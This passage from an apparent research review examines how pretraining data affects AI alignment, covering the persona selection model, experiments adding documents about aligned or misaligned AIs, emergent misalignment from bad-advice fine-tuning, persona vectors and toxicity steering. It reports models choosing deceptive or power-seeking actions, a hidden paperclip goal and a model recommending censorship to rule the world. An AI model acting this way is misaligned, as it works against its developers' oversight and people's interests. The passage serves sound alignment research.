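Bach and colleagues argue against this reading because limiting the size of large gradients, without removing any examples, lowered the rate for Qwen 2.5 only to 31.2%. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the limit may have done little to shrink the model's updates. They used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients.

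They also started only from well-behaved assistants. Harmless examples with large gradients might send a model back towards pretraining, or they might just disrupt whatever it learned last. Under either explanation, the same examples should improve a model that behaves worse than it did after pretraining. An experiment on such a model would therefore also need to measure its divergence from the pretrained model to distinguish the two explanations.

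## Changing the pretraining data

Almost all of the experiments so far changed a model after pretraining. A few researchers have instead varied the pretraining text to see how much of a model's later behaviour comes from it. The persona selection model, mentioned earlier as an explanation for emergent misalignment, is the main theory about what they should find.

### Characters learned in pretraining

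A model trained to predict novels, speeches and forum posts has to learn how many kinds of people talk and act. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They think the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves, though they are unsure how complete this account is. They credit the idea to earlier writers.

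Each post-training example serves as evidence about who the Assistant is. In the simplest case, with only a good character G and a bad character B, the persona selection model amounts to

log [P(G)/P(B)] after = log [P(G)/P(B)] before + Σ log [p(aᵢ | uᵢ, G) / p(aᵢ | uᵢ, B)],

where uᵢ is the request in a training example and aᵢ is the answer. The first term on the right comes from pretraining and the sum comes from post-training. The formula treats good and bad characters alike, so any asymmetry must come from the numbers that go into it.

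Pretraining data may favour bad characters in some cases. Many AIs in fiction behave badly, like HAL 9000 and the Terminator, and one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. Developers may also want an AI that is comfortable with being switched off and can work with many copies of itself, but few fictional characters are like that.

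But pretraining text also contains many helpful professionals, and Marks and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained models already represent such people in much the same way as they later represent the Assistant. A good character may therefore be as easy to select as a bad one. A good character can also be close to a bad one. In one experiment they describe, a model trained to answer like the good Terminator of the second film behaved like the evil Terminator of the first when the year in the prompt was 1984.

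The theory is hard to refute because it is so flexible. For example, Marks and colleagues explain mistakes no human would make as failures to play the character well. But one way to test it is to add good or bad characters to the pretraining text. If the theory is right, this should change the first term of the formula, and at least some of that change should remain after identical post-training.

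### Documents about good and bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran this test on four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out material about AI and about other intelligent machines or creatures behaving badly. The filter was deliberately broad and removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two models got the unfiltered text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

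The researchers tested the models on questions that each pose a dilemma with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions, with an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. All four models then went through the same post-training, with more than two million conversations followed by preference training. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action on these questions. The shifts are differences in log-odds from the unfiltered model at the same stage.

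| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training | Shift before | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | | |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | −0.59 | −0.19 |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned AIs added | 50.8% | 26.9% | +0.24 | −0.38 |
| Unfiltered, with aligned AIs added | 9.2% | 13.2% | −2.08 | −1.26 |

Before post-training, the misaligned documents raised the rate by 6 points and the aligned ones lowered it by 36. In log-odds, the aligned documents had more than eight times the effect of the misaligned ones. The unfiltered model started near the middle of the scale, so the difference can't be explained by the rate having more room to fall than to rise. On another 1,503 questions that no documents were written about, the aligned documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while the misaligned ones left it at 40%.

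The comparison is well matched, with the same situations, similar numbers of documents and the same stage of training, and pushing models in the desirable direction was much easier. One possible reason is that the web already contains a lot of writing about dangerous AI. The filtered model chose misaligned actions less often, which suggests that such writing makes models more likely to choose them, so adding more of it may have little further effect. Accounts of AIs resisting temptation are rarer, so models probably learned more from them.

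The test may also have hidden some of the harmful effect. A model that guesses between two options will choose the misaligned one half the time. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position, which pushed its rate toward 50% because Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders. Its 44.7% rate may therefore partly reflect confusion, and the 50.8% rate after training on the misaligned documents looks like no preference.

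### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only near the end, using about a tenth as many tokens. For some models, they added them during midtraining, a stage of higher-quality data that makes up roughly the last tenth of pretraining. For others, they added them in a further billion tokens of training after midtraining.

| When the documents were added | Misaligned AIs: before and after post-training | Aligned AIs: before and after post-training |
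|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 50.8%, 26.9% | 9.2%, 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 67.2%, 44.6% | 6.0%, 24.2% |
| After midtraining | 73.5%, 45.7% | 0.9%, 15.2% |

Misaligned documents can have a large effect, since a rate of 73.5% is well above what guessing would produce. Before post-training, however, aligned documents had a larger effect. For midtraining, they shifted the log-odds by −2.5, compared with +0.9 for misaligned documents. For the latest stage, the shifts were −4.5 and +1.2. Post-training narrowed the difference. It almost disappeared for the midtraining models (−0.5 and +0.4), but was larger when the prompt told them that they were AI assistants (−1.0 and +0.2).

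As the persona selection model predicts, much of the effect of aligned documents survived post-training. When the documents were included throughout pretraining, about 60% of the shift in log-odds remained. But the figures also fit a simpler description: post-training moved most of the models toward a rate of around 30%, so those that started higher improved and those that started lower got worse. The filtered model was already near that rate and stayed there. Tice and colleagues suggest that the aligned models got worse because the safety data in post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power.

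The model that received misaligned documents throughout doesn't fit this description, because it ended at 26.9%, well below the unfiltered model. Its rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues can't fully explain this, and it could be chance, since they trained only one model per condition. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that descriptions of malign AIs lead to a more malign assistant after post-training. This is true of the models that received the documents late, but the opposite happened in the main experiment.

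Stories about virtuous characters worked much less well than the documents about specific high-stakes choices. Some of these stories were public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, that the researchers rewrote to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. The documents about choices resembled the test questions more closely, so their advantage might not carry over to other situations. Marks and colleagues recommend adding good AI role models, including fictional ones, to training data, and Anthropic's own experiments with stories did improve Claude's behaviour. The models in this study may have been too small to apply lessons from gentle fiction to high-stakes dilemmas.

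Adding the aligned documents throughout reduced the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%, and adding the misaligned ones reduced it to 46%, so neither direction clearly did less harm to ability. A model can also have a low rate of misaligned choices without special pretraining documents. Olmo 3 7B, an ordinary open model whose post-training data Tice and colleagues reused, chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time.

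### Bad advice still causes misalignment

The aligned documents did not protect the model from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned after each kind of fine-tuning, and no kind of pretraining was consistently better than the others. After learning risky financial advice, the model pretrained on the aligned documents recommended absolute censorship as a way to rule the world.

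The persona selection model is compatible with this result. Before post-training, the aligned documents had changed the odds by a factor of about eight. In the invented example used earlier to explain emergent misalignment, a single bad answer multiplied the odds of a malicious character by 25, which would more than cancel that advantage. A single answer shifts the odds less in real training, but a whole dataset of bad advice should still easily outweigh a factor of eight.

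The documents also described only AIs, so the filtered text still contained human swindlers, bullies and quacks, and training on bad advice could make a model behave like them. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so emergent misalignment may depend more on these human examples than on stories about AI.

The aligned model did keep its advantage through harmless training. Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and the models' rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same. The researchers found no sign of a return toward each model's behaviour before post-training, although elasticity would predict one. The contrast with training on bad advice suggests that the content of later training matters more than the amount.

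Other experiments tested whether pretraining affects how far the effects of bad fine-tuning spread. Askin and colleagues used an artificial world of symbol sequences, where "aligned" and "misaligned" are arbitrary names for two valid answers. They varied the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%, then trained each model to give misaligned answers in one subject area and aligned answers in all others.

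On the easiest task, this narrow training raised the rate of misaligned answers in other subject areas by 15% to 18%, whatever the pretraining mix. On the hardest task, the increase grew from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned pretraining examples rose. The effect in the training's own subject area also grew, but that doesn't explain all of the growth in other areas, where the effect rose from 20% to 37% of the effect in the training's own area.

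Swapping the "good" and "bad" labels wouldn't change the arithmetic, so the result suggests that plenty of good examples in pretraining should help good fine-tuning spread just as bad examples help bad fine-tuning, at least on tasks the model hasn't learned well. The easier direction would depend on how common each behaviour is in the pretraining text. Real text is less symmetrical than this experiment, because good and bad answers may also differ in how varied or complicated they are.

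In real models, pretraining seems to explain only part of what happens after harmful fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues scored how harmless pretrained Qwen models' answers were on each test question, then did the same for misaligned versions of the models. On the two larger question sets (320 and 1,414 questions), the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation between questions. The models' activations on the questions before harmful fine-tuning predicted more, 20% to 50% of the variation in the later scores.

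### When models learn traits

If bad characters were learned much earlier than good ones, they might be easier to select in later training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied 17 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B from different points in its pretraining. A pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions to play a role, so they had each version continue stories about a character who was evil in some and harmless in others. The difference between the average activations for the evil and harmless stories gave a direction for evil. They found directions for sycophancy, rudeness and humour in the same way.

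Moskvoretskii and colleagues could first extract usable directions after about 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may form earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherent text. Steering toward evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering toward humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining. They suggest this is because evil is common online and simple to express, whereas humour takes more skill with language.

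The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but they could still steer the finished assistant toward the same traits. Post-training therefore seems to weaken undesirable characters without erasing them. In Olmo, supervised fine-tuning reduced only rudeness, and preference training produced most of the reduction in evil and sycophancy. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus 8B.

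The early appearance of a direction for evil is not good evidence that models learn undesirable traits before desirable ones. The direction runs from harmless stories to evil ones, so a model that has it must already distinguish the two, and subtracting it should move the model toward harmlessness. Three of the four traits were undesirable, and the fourth, humour, is a poor stand-in for honesty or kindness. A better test would compare desirable and undesirable traits that are equally common and easy to express.

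### Toxic text and later detoxification

If models learn about bad behaviour early, one possible precaution is to remove bad text from the pretraining data. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that models given further training on cleaner text could still produce toxic language when prompted. It suggested that toxic examples might be more salient to a model and therefore harder to unlearn, an early version of the claim that bad traits are easier to acquire than to remove.

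*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how toxic pretraining data affects a model with one billion parameters. The researchers trained every version of the model on the same cleaned web text. For some versions, they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, which made up as much as 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of reducing the models' toxicity. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts.

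| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering also damaged its ability to predict ordinary text more than it damaged the clean model's. Medium steering of this model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean one, so comparing those two is fairer. The toxicity scores were 8.2 for this model and 19.8 for the clean one. Steering worked less well once toxic text made up more than 10% of the data, but still better than in the clean model.

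Li and colleagues explain this by how cleanly a model represents toxicity. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions in its activations, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity is highly entangled with another concept, steering against it also disturbs that other concept. In a tiny artificial model, concepts became less entangled as they appeared more often in the training data. In the larger models, simple classifiers could detect toxic text from the activations slightly more accurately after toxic pretraining.

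A cleaner direction for toxicity should make it easier to increase as well as to reduce. Li and colleagues only tried to reduce it, so their results show that bad pretraining data can make a bad trait easier to remove, but not that the model becomes easier to improve than to corrupt. Without steering, prompts designed to defeat safeguards succeeded 82% of the time against the model pretrained on toxic data and 80% of the time against the one pretrained on clean data. With strong steering, the rates fell to 38.5% and 46%.

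The same mechanism might explain why, in the study by Tice and colleagues, misaligned documents throughout pretraining led to a lower rate of misaligned choices after post-training. Early exposure may have given the model a clear representation of misaligned behaviour, which post-training could then suppress. Misaligned documents introduced later in training didn't have this effect, possibly because they raised the rate too far for the same post-training to reverse.

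Models may not need toxic text to learn about harmful behaviour. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful web pages to explain why the behaviour was dangerous, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on safe text and introduced this material at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or not at all. Immediately after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful prompts. That model had also seen none of the refusal examples, so ignorance of harmful subjects may not explain its poor result.

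Models that first received the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest before being fine-tuned on harmless mathematics data. After that fine-tuning, the models that had received it from the start or after 20% did best. Models that received it earlier also complied with more harmless requests, so they hadn't simply learned to refuse everything.
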